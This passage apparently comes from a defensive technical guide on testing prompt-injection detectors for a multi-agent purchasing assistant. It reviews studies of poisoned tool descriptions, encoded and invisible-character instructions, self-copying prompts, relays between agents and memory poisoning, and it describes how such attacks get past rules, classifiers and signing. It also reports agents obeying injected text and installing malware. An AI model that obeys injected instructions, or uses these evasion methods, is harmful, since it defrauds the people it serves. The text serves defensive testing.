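Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without a defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to a judge model and 15.4% according to programs that looked for concrete damage. Rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but many of the Claude runs hit a cost limit and stopped early, so its low rate isn't evidence of robustness. GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the attacks and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so an employee who checks only whether the work got done would rarely notice anything wrong.

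INFUSE breaks these results down by model, task and type of threat, but not by surface, so they don't show whether file names are riskier than logs. The rates by task, which range from 4.6% for image processing to 51.6% for technical writing, don't show this either, because the tasks differ in much more than their surfaces. The project has released its run records with the surface labels, so other researchers could calculate the rates for each surface.

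The benchmark also tested two guard models on a selection of attacks and tasks with a high ASR. The guards checked what the agent was about to read, and a placeholder replaced anything they flagged. The ASR fell from 58.2% to 43.8% with Qwen3Guard and to 44.0% with Llama Guard 3. Telling the agent after every step to ignore instructions in files and terminal output worked better, with an ASR of 14.3%. The defences ran on partly different sets of tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain. INFUSE gives no FPR for the guards.

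Detectors need a separate test for where in a file an instruction appears. Of INFUSE's 56 attacks, 50 go at the end of the text, five at the start and none in the middle. A detector with a short window could do badly on those 50 because it never reaches them. The purchasing team should plant the same harmless test instruction at the start, middle and end of a long log. It should also plant it in an attachment's file name, a table heading, the payee field and an error message that repeats part of a rejected invoice.

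As in the tests on tool outputs, it should put harmless text in the same places. CASCADE's test set shows why, because it contains many texts twice, once alone and once inside a short imitation of a tool call:

| Texts | Flagged by CASCADE's rules: alone | In the wrapper | Flagged by the whole system: alone | In the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 747 harmless pairs | 6.0% | 100% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
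| 2,493 malicious pairs | 43.6% | 97.8% | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The improvement on malicious texts means little, because their wrappers also contained attack phrases. A program that checked only for those wrappers would have caught 72.8% of all the attacks in the test set with no false alarms. The wrapper for harmless texts was neutral, yet the rules flagged every harmless text inside it. Attack and harmless texts need identical wrappers, or the test may measure how well a detector recognises the wrapper.

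Configuration files are especially risky because an agent may treat them as orders from its operator. Maloyan and Namiot describe tests in which instructions planted in coding assistants' rules files succeeded 41% to 84% of the time. They also describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) that let an injection make the assistant edit its own settings so that later actions no longer needed the user's approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. A detector on tool outputs won't receive a configuration file if the software loads it when the agent starts.

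### Tool descriptions load before the first tool call

The same timing problem affects tool descriptions. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard released in late 2024. A session runs roughly as follows:

1. The software asks each tool server for a list of its tools.
2. It puts their names, descriptions and parameters into the model's context.
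3. The user makes a request, and the model chooses a tool.
4. The tool runs and returns an output.
5. A detector on tool outputs checks that output.

A poisoned tool description can influence the choice in step 3, before the detector has read anything. The poisoned tool doesn't have to run, because its description can contain instructions for the model to misuse a different tool, whose output may look normal when it reaches the detector.

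A model may not follow the authority levels that its vendor documents. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the authority that several vendors assign to each channel. Tool definitions written by the application's developer rank high, while descriptions from MCP servers have no authority. But if the software puts both into one list, the model may have trouble telling them apart. This could help explain why, in the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was vulnerable through tool descriptions but not through tool outputs.

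*MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences sit, lists several products that scan tool descriptions before the agent starts, including MCP-Scan, MCP-Shield and Cisco's MCP Scanner. These scanners miss attacks that arrive through other channels. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran the Cisco scanner, using only its pattern rules, on 1,907 sessions with a tool list. Another 2,068 sessions had no tool list to scan, and their attacks came through files, web pages, memory, retrieved documents or the user. The purchasing team needs a check at start-up and another on tool outputs.

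A scanner that examines only a tool's code can miss an attack in its description. *ContextLeak* (2026) tested the scanner MCPScan on tools whose code was harmless but whose names and descriptions carried the attack. The two stages of MCPScan that analyse code flagged nothing. Only the stage that uses a language model to judge the description could detect the attack.

Even a careful reviewer can approve a tool description without seeing all of it if it contains characters that the approval screen doesn't draw. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) attributes this to a gap between the description the screen displays and the one the software delivers to the model. The screen should show such characters as visible codes, and the team should store a hash of the approved description so that the software can stop if the supplier later changes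 it.

*MindGuard* (2025) instead examines the model's attention to each tool's description when the model calls a tool. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş give its true positive rate as 91.2% at a false positive rate of 0.9%. However, MindGuard's test counts a run as positive only if the agent obeyed the poisoned description, and as negative if the agent ignored it, so the 91.2% is the share of successful attacks it caught, not the share of all poisoned descriptions. Like a probe, the method requires access to the model's internals.

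Poisoned descriptions seem to be uncommon in public collections so far. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in the mcp.so registry, four of them demonstrations. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite a survey that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen servers (four or five servers).

### What encodings do to rules, classifiers and judges

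Damianakis and Psounis distinguish hidden text from encoded text. White text on a white page is invisible to people, but the model receives it as ordinary words, so catching it needs a detector that reads the extracted text. Base64 text is in plain view, but whoever inspects it needs a decoder to read it.

| Class | Pattern rule | Trained classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters between letters | Misses the phrase because the characters interrupt it | Receives unfamiliar fragments in place of known words | May still recognise the words |
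| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | Misses the phrase because the character codes differ | Receives unfamiliar fragments | May still recognise the words |
| Base64 | Misses the phrase | Receives fragments with little connection to the words | Has to decode the string, and may not try |
| Text hidden from people | Matches if the extracted text includes it | Scores it normally if the extracted text includes it | Same, but misses it in an image of the page |

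These are tendencies, and a detector trained on encoded attacks may do better. In the study of executable programs, a small change in punctuation got all 20 attacks past a pattern rule, but the classifier still caught them all.

An encoded instruction is dangerous only if the agent can decode it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models on instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. Tools made the biggest practical difference, because a model that can run code can decode text it would otherwise ignore. The highest compliance rates, between 69% and 100%, came only when the prompt also explained how to decode the text. The paper treats those rates as a measure of what the models can do with help, not of how often they would follow such instructions without it.

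A ranking of models is therefore a poor guide for the purchasing team. Its web-research agent might be able to run code while its payments agent can't, even if both use the same model. The team should give each agent a harmless encoded request, with its usual tools enabled, and repeat the test after every model update.

Judges can also go wrong when they can't decode something. *CASHEWS* (2026), which prepares software packages for a language model to check for malware, includes one malicious package containing a compressed, Base64-encoded program that the decoder couldn't open. When *CASHEWS* replaced the long string with a short placeholder, DeepSeek V4 Flash's estimate that the package was malicious rose from 0.3 to 0.9. This is a single example from a neighbouring field, but it suggests testing a judge both with and without undecoded strings.

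### A harmless sentence in Base64

Suppose a rule flags any text that contains the phrase "water the plants". It matches this sentence:

Please water the plants.

Base64 takes three bytes at a time and writes them as four characters from a set of 64. The 24 characters of the sentence become 32:

UGxlYXNlIHdhdGVyIHRoZSBwbGFudHMu

The rule finds no match in the encoded string because neither the phrase nor any of its words appears there. Decoding the string restores the original sentence, and the rule matches again.

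Base64 is harder to find in a real document because ordinary words can be valid Base64. "Supplier", for example, has eight letters, all from the permitted set, but it decodes to six meaningless bytes. Decoding every word would waste time and send a lot of nonsense to the detector. The team can set a minimum length for strings to decode and keep only results that consist mostly of readable characters.

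### Results before and after normalisation

Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same text to one standard form. A common method, NFKC, turns full-width letters and other variants into plain ones. It doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters, so look-alikes need a separate replacement table. NFKC also leaves many invisible characters in place, so these need a separate step.

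*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how such cleaning affects attacks on systems that answer questions from web pages. Its 6,200 test pages hid instructions in five kinds of places. One defence removed hidden page elements, and another normalised the Unicode. The last column shows the results when answers must also cite the retrieved text.

| Hiding place | ASR with no defence | Hidden elements removed | Unicode normalised | All defences |
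|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Normalisation and removing hidden elements each helped almost only against their own class of attack, and neither did much about labels for screen readers. A team that installs one and tests it on the matching attack could easily think it had solved the whole problem. Normalisation added only 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and removing hidden elements added 31.

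These are attack success rates, not detection rates, for systems with no injection detector. The distinction matters because removing invisible characters destroys an instruction made entirely of them, but restores a readable instruction if they only separate visible letters. The restored instruction then has to go through a detector.

Better evidence on detection comes from a related field, the detection of AI-written text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), adding zero-width characters made one detector wrongly flag 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written. Cleaning the texts reduced this to 1.0% and made 97% of them byte-for-byte identical to the originals. When the attack used look-alike letters, cleaning restored detection to 86–104% of its normal level. When the attack also replaced words, detection recovered to only 16–91%, because cleaning can't undo a change of wording.

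*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* reports that its scanner, without extra decoding, detected injections disguised with look-alike letters, zero-width characters, full-width letters, HTML codes and comments, but missed those in Base64 or URL-encoded text. The paper presents these results as a checklist, without detection rates.

Rules can miss many attacks even when they decode the input first. CASCADE's separate rule engine decodes seven formats and checks 93 patterns against four versions of every input. On distinct texts without wrappers, it caught 43.5% of the attacks and flagged 6.0% of the harmless texts. Many attacks used wording that none of the patterns covered.

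### Normalise, decode, scan and compare

The purchasing team can run the test in four steps.

Text should be normalised in a copy and the original kept, because the difference between the two versions is evidence. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, replaces look-alike letters, standardises punctuation and accents, removes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces, in that order. It applies these steps only when the detector is in use, because cleaning the training data as well would remove disguised examples from which the classifier could learn.

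The decoder tries a fixed list of formats and repeats until nothing changes or it reaches a limit on depth, size or time. The limits guard against an attacker sending a small file that expands into an enormous one. The log should record when the decoder stopped at a limit, so that nobody mistakes a partly decoded string for a clean one.

**The detector scores the original, the normalised copy and each decoded passage**, and the system uses the highest score. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) applies its rules only to the cleaned text. This is simpler but discards clues in the original, such as a long run of invisible characters.

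**Compare the results.** With the same instruction in plain and disguised form, each pattern points to a different repair:

| Original version | Normalised or decoded version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | The detector copes with the disguise |
| Missed | Flagged | The disguise caused the miss, so the new step helps |
| Missed | Missed | The detector doesn't recognise the instruction, or the decoder failed |
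| Flagged | Missed | The detector reacts to the disguise, so harmless encoded text may set it off |

If the plain form also goes undetected, more decoding won't help.

The cleaning steps can interfere with one another. The sanitiser in *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for personal AI assistants, removes zero-width characters and later inserts one to stop outside text from closing a code block. The inserted character is harmless by itself, but if the next component raises an alarm for zero-width characters, it could flag any document with a code block. The team should run clean documents through the whole sequence rather than through each component separately.

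The team also has to decide which version the agent receives. Passing on the normalised text ensures that the detector and the model process the same input, but it can damage data. Removing accents turns "Müller" into "Muller", which might no longer match the name on a bank account, and replacing look-alikes garbles genuine Russian or Greek. A reasonable compromise is to remove invisible characters from both versions, except those the channel needs, and replace look-alikes only in the detector's copy.

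### False alarms and what remains unread

Each additional version of a text can cause another false alarm. With three versions and a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on each, the combined FPR lies between 1% and 3%, depending on how often the same texts cause false alarms in more than one version. The team should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless text. This may lower detection of plain attacks, so the team should report that effect too.

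Flagging every encoding would cause many false alarms. Emails carry logos and attachments in Base64, web addresses contain percent codes, and some emoji and scripts need invisible joining characters. In *CASHEWS*, the decoding step found something to decode in 89.1% of the files. *Reverse CAPTCHA* recommends filtering the specific patterns that can carry hidden text, because a filter on broad Unicode categories would also remove parts of legitimate emoji.

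The same encoding can be normal in one channel and suspicious in another. A long Base64 string is routine in an email attachment but has no obvious purpose in the payee field. *ClawGuard* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls, uses this kind of context for shell commands, asking the user to approve any that look heavily disguised, even if no rule recognises them. This works where such commands are rare, but employees who get a warning for every encoded logo in an email will soon approve requests without checking them.

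Decoders will miss some hidden text. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* didn't test nested encodings, such as compressed data inside Base64, and the decoder in *CASHEWS* failed on that combination. An attacker can also invent a code and explain it elsewhere in the document. No fixed list of decoders covers that case, although the explanation is readable text that a detector can examine. For each channel, the team should keep a separate count of strings that the decoder couldn't open, so that they aren't counted as harmless.

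## Test messages passed between agents

When one agent summarises a document for another, a detector placed on the messages between them may have very little left to recognise. A decoder can't recover the original wording from a summary, although it can often recover an instruction hidden in an encoding.

### One invoice, two relays

Before any money is transferred, the mailbox agent summarises the fraudulent invoice for the orchestrator, which turns the summary into a payment request.

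| Reader | Text | Source the reader sees | Who seems to want the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox agent | A note telling the assistant that the supplier's account has changed and that it must pay the new one | An email from outside the firm | The supplier |
| Orchestrator | "The invoice matches the order. The supplier has a new account, ending 3391." | The mailbox agent | A colleague reporting a fact |
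| Payments agent | Payee, amount, account and reference | The orchestrator | The employee |

The first relay replaces the outside sender's name with the mailbox agent's and turns a command into a statement of fact. The second relay leaves only a number in a field. The payments agent receives that number from the orchestrator, whose requests it is designed to carry out.

This can work even when the mailbox agent behaves correctly, because an accurate summary of a false document is enough. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a similar case in a small experiment with agents that arranged meetings. The models refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false information when a user presented it as fact.

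A detector at the system's edge checks what users type and, if the team has connected it there, what tools return. The agents write the summary and the payment request inside the system, so neither crosses that edge. An edge detector can catch the attack only when the mail tool delivers the PDF.

### What a detector on the messages would read

The team could put another detector on the messages, but they might contain nothing that looks suspicious. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 8,400 emails in ordinary business language. The emails came in pairs that differed in one clause, which claimed authority for a request in one version and was neutral in the other. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. These results suggest that both classifiers depend on typical attack wording, which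 a summary may remove. They aren't miss rates for attacks, because an email that claims authority can be genuine.

A stricter detector could have the opposite problem. If it is trained to find instructions to an AI, it might flag every subtask from the orchestrator, because each one is such an instruction. Reports back to the orchestrator should contain findings rather than orders, so the team could use a lower threshold for them. In the purchasing assistant, three messages go in each direction.

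*PromptSleuth* (2025) compares tasks instead of wording. It summarises the tasks in the system prompt and the user's prompt, then looks for tasks outside the intended scope. According to the paper, this removes the effect of paraphrasing. A similar check on agent messages might detect an extra task added to a summary, such as forwarding the supplier list. It would probably miss the fraudulent invoice, because the employee did ask for a payment and only the account number is wrong.

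No published study seems to have measured a detector's true-positive rate on the same attacks before and after a relaying agent rewords them. Rates from other channels can't substitute for this measurement. Liu expects rates to differ even between simulated and real tool outputs, because a change of format alone can shift a detector's false-positive rate.

### Requests from another agent

The receiving agent may also be less careful with a request from another agent than with the same request from a user or a document. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware on the computer they ran on. When a user typed the malicious request, 17 models did so at least once. When the request was hidden in a retrieved document, 15 did. When one agent read the document and asked a second agent to run the command, all 18 did. Llama 4 had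 resisted both of the other attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted the request hidden in the document.

Lupinacci and colleagues ran six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable after a single success, so the 100% doesn't mean that every request succeeded. With 18 independent runs, a model that obeyed 10% of the time would count as vulnerable in 85% of such tests (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

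They attribute the result to trust between agents, but the second agent's only job was to execute the first agent's instructions. It also received the command without the persuasive sentences that surrounded it in the document. To isolate the effect of trust, a person would have to send the same command, also without those sentences, to the same agent. The missing sentences may matter more than trust for a detector, because they could have been the easiest part to recognise.

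Relays don't always spread an attack. In Wang's tests, the Claude models never copied the marker into shared memory, and in Pai's debates, when only one Llama agent had read a position, the others never adopted it.

A second agent's approval isn't necessarily an independent check. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a payment agent that accepts a compromised agent's analysis as legitimate. It also describes an attack on both an agent and its auditor, in which the auditor has instructions to approve whatever the first agent produces. If the purchasing team adds an agent to review payments, that agent shouldn't rely only on the invoice the first agent read.

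### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a paper for the ICML conference, compares attacks through user input, tools and agent messages in a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator coordinates five agents, which retrieve company filings, run calculations, analyse data, check compliance and produce the output. The agents' system prompts included instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

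Paul and Nandy defined 14 types of attack, which they call vectors, and created 50 payloads for each. Two security researchers wrote the first examples, templates produced variations, and the researchers revised payloads that failed in early rounds. Paul and Nandy ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

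| Route | Success rate of each attack | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions 22%, posing as a system message 18%, changing the task midway 16% | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned document 48%, API response 44%, tool description 42%, altered output format 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's answer 36%, imitation of system messages 34%, an answer long enough to crowd out the receiver's instructions 28%, subtasks for the wrong agent 26% | 31% |
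| Cascades through the orchestrator | Misrouted tasks 32%, corrupted final results 28%, a compromised task that won't end 24% | 28% |

Each rate is the highest of the three models' rates, so the averages may combine results from different models and not describe any system that someone could run. Taking the highest also inflates the rates. If an attack had a true success rate of 30% on each model and the results were independent, the highest of three sample rates, each from a sample of 50, would average about 35%.

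The 31% attack success rate for messages between agents is hard to compare with the 43% for tool outputs. The paper says that the attacker controls content and not the agents, yet it describes attacks on messages as coming from an agent that is already compromised. It doesn't say how the tests compromised that agent. If the tests started with a malicious message, the 31% leaves out the step of compromising the first agent. With a 43% chance of compromising the first agent through a tool output and a 31% chance of then influencing the second, an attacker would succeed about 13% of the time if the steps are independent.

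Paul and Nandy also report that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable. They name only four agents as targets in their list of attacks, so the other two may just have faced fewer attempts.

They then tested four defences, separately and together:

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
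| Sanitising at agent boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection on messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

These figures are attack success rates. Paul and Nandy don't report a detection rate for any of the defences or the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completed.

### What signing can stop

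In the signing defence, each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agent, the task and the earlier contributors behind it. The receiver quarantines unsigned messages. Paul and Nandy say the drop from 31% to 2.8% occurred because injected instructions can't forge a valid signature.

However, a compromised agent doesn't need to forge anything. If the mailbox agent copies an instruction from the invoice into its summary, its software signs the summary as usual. The signature proves that the mailbox agent sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the content is free of injected instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) discusses three studies of attacks that spread between agents. In all three, the attacker needed no access to the internal channels, because the compromised agent passed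 the attack on through its normal interface.

The numbers don't fit the explanation either. The paper credits signing with preventing three of the four attacks on messages, but not the overlong answer, which succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had no effect on that attack and stopped the other three completely, the average success rate would be 7% (28 ÷ 4), not 2.8%.

One possible explanation is that the tests inserted attack messages directly into the channel, without signatures. Signing would then have stopped an outsider from posing as an agent, which is useful but addresses a different threat. Receivers may also have used the provenance record to reject some signed messages, though the paper mentions no rule for doing so.

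The purchasing team can test this by planting the attack in an invoice and letting the real mailbox agent read the invoice, then write and sign the summary. If the payments agent still pays the wrong account, the signature hasn't stopped the attack.

The provenance record could be more useful than the signature if something acts on it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives a reviewing model the user's original request, the action the agent is about to take, and the source of each value, with an excerpt. In the purchasing assistant, this would show that the new account number came from an emailed PDF. The reviewing model also receives documents that the agent read but didn't cite, because agents sometimes follow a document's instruction and attribute the value to the user. The team should therefore have its software record the sources rather than ask the agents to report them.

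### Problems with the other defence figures

The sanitiser checks the format and length of each message and uses a classifier to look for instructions. According to Paul and Nandy, it covers every message that enters or leaves an agent, but the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at exactly 31%. The length limit was meant to stop overlong answers, one of the four attacks in that category, so it should have made some difference. Perhaps the sanitiser didn't run on internal messages in this test, or perhaps its classifier had to let internal instructions through because the orchestrator's ordinary subtasks are instructions too.

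The classifier has a false positive rate of 2.3%. If it checked all 15 messages in the paper's typical workflow and its errors were independent, about 30% of harmless workflows would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

Paul and Nandy say that anomaly detection catches 84% of cascading attempts. This figure matches the relative fall in attack success from 28% to 4.5%, so it isn't a TPR. Of every 100 attempts, 72 would have failed anyway, and the paper doesn't report how many of those the detector flagged. If the detector stopped everything it flagged, its TPR could be anywhere from 23.5% to 95.5%. The paper gives no FPR.

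Paul and Nandy report a combined result of 4.2%, but the last row of the table averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each category. Some of the rates also can't come from 50 payloads per attack. At that number, the four attacks between agents make 200 attempts, so each success adds half a percentage point, and neither 2.8% nor 1.2% is possible. The defended tests may have used a different number of payloads, but the paper doesn't give one.

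The rates without defences are still rough evidence that attacks on internal messages can work against 2024 models. The team shouldn't rely on the 2.8% or 4.2% figures to choose a defence.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Some attacks are designed to survive relays by making each agent repeat them. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted a prompt in an email, PDF or web page. The prompt told the first agent to carry out a task and pass the whole prompt on. They tested chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks' goals were scams, malicious links, manipulated content and data theft.

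When every agent could read the full message history, copying raised the success rate for the first three goals by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. Copying didn't help with data theft once the chain had more than three agents. Lee and Tiwari suggest that repeating the prompt made an already complicated task harder.

When agents received only part of the history, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, because the attack stopped spreading if one agent failed to repeat the prompt. Attacks that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Limiting the history can therefore slow an attack, but it may also hide the original document from an agent meant to check it.

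Lee and Tiwari also tried putting the sending agent's name in front of each message. On its own, this cut attack success by only 5%. Another defence, which marks text from agents with a special symbol, allowed 76% of attacks after the researchers revised the prompt to get around it. Combining the two defences stopped every attack. All the attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones might do better. A name tag also identifies only the last sender. In the purchasing assistant, the tag would read "mailbox agent", which is information the orchestrator already has, and wouldn't show that the text came from an emailed PDF.

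A self-copying injection must keep its wording largely intact, which helps the defender. A program can search for long passages that appear in an outside document and then in successive agent messages. This works without a description of what an attack looks like, but it would also flag legal footers and quoted invoice lines, so the team would have to measure its false alarms.

Newer attacks can work even when agents don't preserve their wording. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies assistants that belong to different people and are connected only by the files those people share. The assistants summarise, paraphrase or omit parts of the attack, so it degrades with each handover. The main version of the attack therefore tells each assistant to send new files through the attacker's web service, which inserts an intact copy of the attack.

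In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, this attack reached 60–80% of the agents, in chains of up to eight handovers. The researchers tuned the attack for each model, and it works only if the assistants can send files to an unknown service. Blocking connections to unknown services stops this version of the attack. A detector on incoming files would also receive the full original wording each time, unlike a detector that reads the purchasing assistant's summaries.

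### Unusual patterns in the message graph

Instead of judging each message separately, a detector can look at who sends what to whom. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, represent a multi-agent system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. Their monitor works in three stages:

1. It checks whether each agent or tool behaves according to its role.
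2. It checks each message or call for injected instructions.
3. It compares the path through the graph with a library of known attack paths.

If a path looks suspicious, the monitor repeats the first two checks with a lower threshold. If it still finds nothing, it sends the case to a person. The team that sets up the monitor also has to decide which paths are normal. He et al. decided against treating every unexpected path as an attack because that would cause too many false positives.

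They evaluated the monitor in two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One. They report that the monitor detected the attacks but give no TPR or FPR. In the email assistant, both attacks followed the same path as harmless messages, so only the messages' content or the agents' behaviour could reveal them. The fraudulent invoice also follows the normal path, from the mailbox agent through the orchestrator to the payments agent.

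Signing would also have missed an attack in the Magentic-One log. A text file contained a fake conversation between the agents in which the user approved a script. After the file-reading agent returned this text, the real orchestrator told the code agent to run the script, which uploaded a settings file to an outside server. The file-reading agent's message could have carried a valid signature because it was genuine, even though it contained the fake approval.

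Pan, Liu and colleagues argue in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that existing graph detectors rely on sentence-level information and overlook clues in individual words. Even word-level clues may not help with a payment request that contains only a name and some numbers.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports detection rates for attacks that arrive in fragments and are assembled later. Its trained detector flagged 99.5% of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on runs without an injection. Counting runs with a failed injection as negatives too raised the false-alarm rate for one version of the detector from 1.1% to 27.6%. Many of those extra alarms might be welcome, since an attacker had planted something. The purchasing team should keep failed attacks separate from harmless runs, or its false-alarm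 rate will depend on how often attacks fail.

### The Amazon Bedrock tests

In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, attacked a multi-agent application on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The application was a public energy-management demo with one supervisor and three specialist agents, all using Amazon's Nova Premier model. The attacker had the access of an ordinary user of the chat window.

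Unit 42 worked out how the application routed requests, then found out which specialist agents it had. Unit 42 then told the supervisor to pass a message to one of them without changing or summarising it. As a result, the solar-panel agent created a fraudulent ticket asking for a refund and free credits. Other attacks revealed the agents' instructions and the details of their tools.

The researchers had switched off Bedrock's Guardrails and its pre-processing step. When they enabled the built-in Guardrail for prompt attacks, it stopped every attack they demonstrated. They found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or the false-positive rate. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing protection product.

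This is good news for applications where attackers can only use the chat window, because the whole attack crosses the edge in its original words. We can infer little from it about the purchasing assistant, where the employee's request is harmless and the attack arrives in a PDF.

The routing also affects where a detector should go. In one Bedrock mode, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist, bypassing the supervisor. If the only detector were attached to the supervisor, it would miss those requests.

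### Measure detection before and after each relay

The purchasing team can fill the gap in the research for its own system by planting attacks in a set of invoices and running the real agents with payments switched off. It saves the text at three points: the mail tool's output, the mailbox agent's summary and the orchestrator's payment request. A person then checks whether each saved text still contains the attacker's instruction or account number. If a summary contains neither, leaving it unflagged doesn't count as a miss.

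The results might look like this, with invented numbers and a threshold for each point that gives a 1% FPR on harmless messages from that point:

| Inspection point | Texts that still carry the attack | Flagged | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail tool's output | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Summary | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Payment request | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 14 flagged summaries, only those from the 20 invoices that the first detector missed would add coverage.

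To find out why the TPR fell, the team can score the summaries and the original lines again with different source labels:

| Version | Wording | Source label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Outside email |
| B | Original | Mailbox agent |
| C | Summary | Outside email |
| D | Summary | Mailbox agent |

If the TPR is lower for B than for A, the lost label is probably the cause, and the software can restore it. If the TPR is much lower for C than for A, the new wording is the cause, and the detector may need the original passage alongside the summary. Many classifiers don't accept a source label, so their TPR will be the same for A and B.

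The team should also give all four versions to the receiving agent and record what it does. If the agent questions an account change in version C but accepts it in version D, it is relying on the label, so the system should preserve the label. As in the tests on tool outputs, the harmless messages should include genuine account changes, and these should have passed through the same two relays.

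## Test text stored in memory

A message between agents affects the current task, but a stored record can affect tasks months later. If the orchestrator saves the fraudulent account number in the supplier's record in September, the payments agent can use it in October to pay a genuine invoice. Nothing that arrives in October contains the attack, so a detector that scans that month's emails will miss it. A test of memory therefore needs at least two sessions, one in which an agent reads the attack and a later one in which an agent retrieves the stored text.

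### How text enters memory and returns

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes by which an agent writes to long-term memory.

| Route | What starts the write | What determines the stored text | Example in the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit write | An instruction to remember something | The instruction | An employee asks the assistant to remember a supplier's delivery days |
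| Standing policy | Any text that fits a rule in the system prompt, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement | The mailbox agent saves a new contact from an email |
| Session summary | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | A day of invoices becomes half a page of notes |
| Reusable procedure | A finished task that the agent considers worth repeating | The model's judgement | The steps for paying a foreign supplier become a saved procedure |

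An attacker needs to inject a command only when the agent writes to memory on explicit instruction. If the agent has a standing policy of saving useful information, a false statement that looks useful can be enough. To get a claim into a summary, the attacker can repeat it until it looks important, or make the document long enough to trigger the summary while the claim is still in context. A poisoned procedure may be the most dangerous because the agent carries out its steps. Dash and colleagues also warn that if an agent refines its procedures after each run, it could build new steps on a poisoned one, though they tested only one later session.

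The wording of incoming text doesn't always show how an agent will store it. The paper's example of a false record of a past task is worded almost the same as its example of a poisoned procedure. One agent might store that text as an experience, while another turns it into a procedure.

Systems also differ in how they bring stored text back into the model's context. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has to call a search tool to read its memory. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, without a tool call. Other systems select the entries most similar to the user's request.

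### Four places to inspect

A detector can inspect the text when it arrives, when the agent writes it to memory, when it returns to a model's context, or when the agent acts on it.

| Inspection point | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original wording, the sender and any hidden text | Whether the agent will store it, and in what words |
| Write | The exact entry, the route and any older entry it would replace | The original wording and source, unless the software passes them on |
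| Read | The entry and the request it is about to influence | The source, unless the software saved it with the entry |
| Action | The tool call and its arguments, such as payee and amount | Which entry supplied the values, unless the software tracked them |

In the purchasing assistant, an input detector receives an email that mentions a new bank account. A detector that runs when the assistant writes to memory can also receive the supplier's existing record and the fact that no employee asked for a change. When the assistant reads from memory in October, a detector receives only an account number in a supplier record, which looks the same whether it is genuine or fraudulent.

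### Commands and false facts in MPBench

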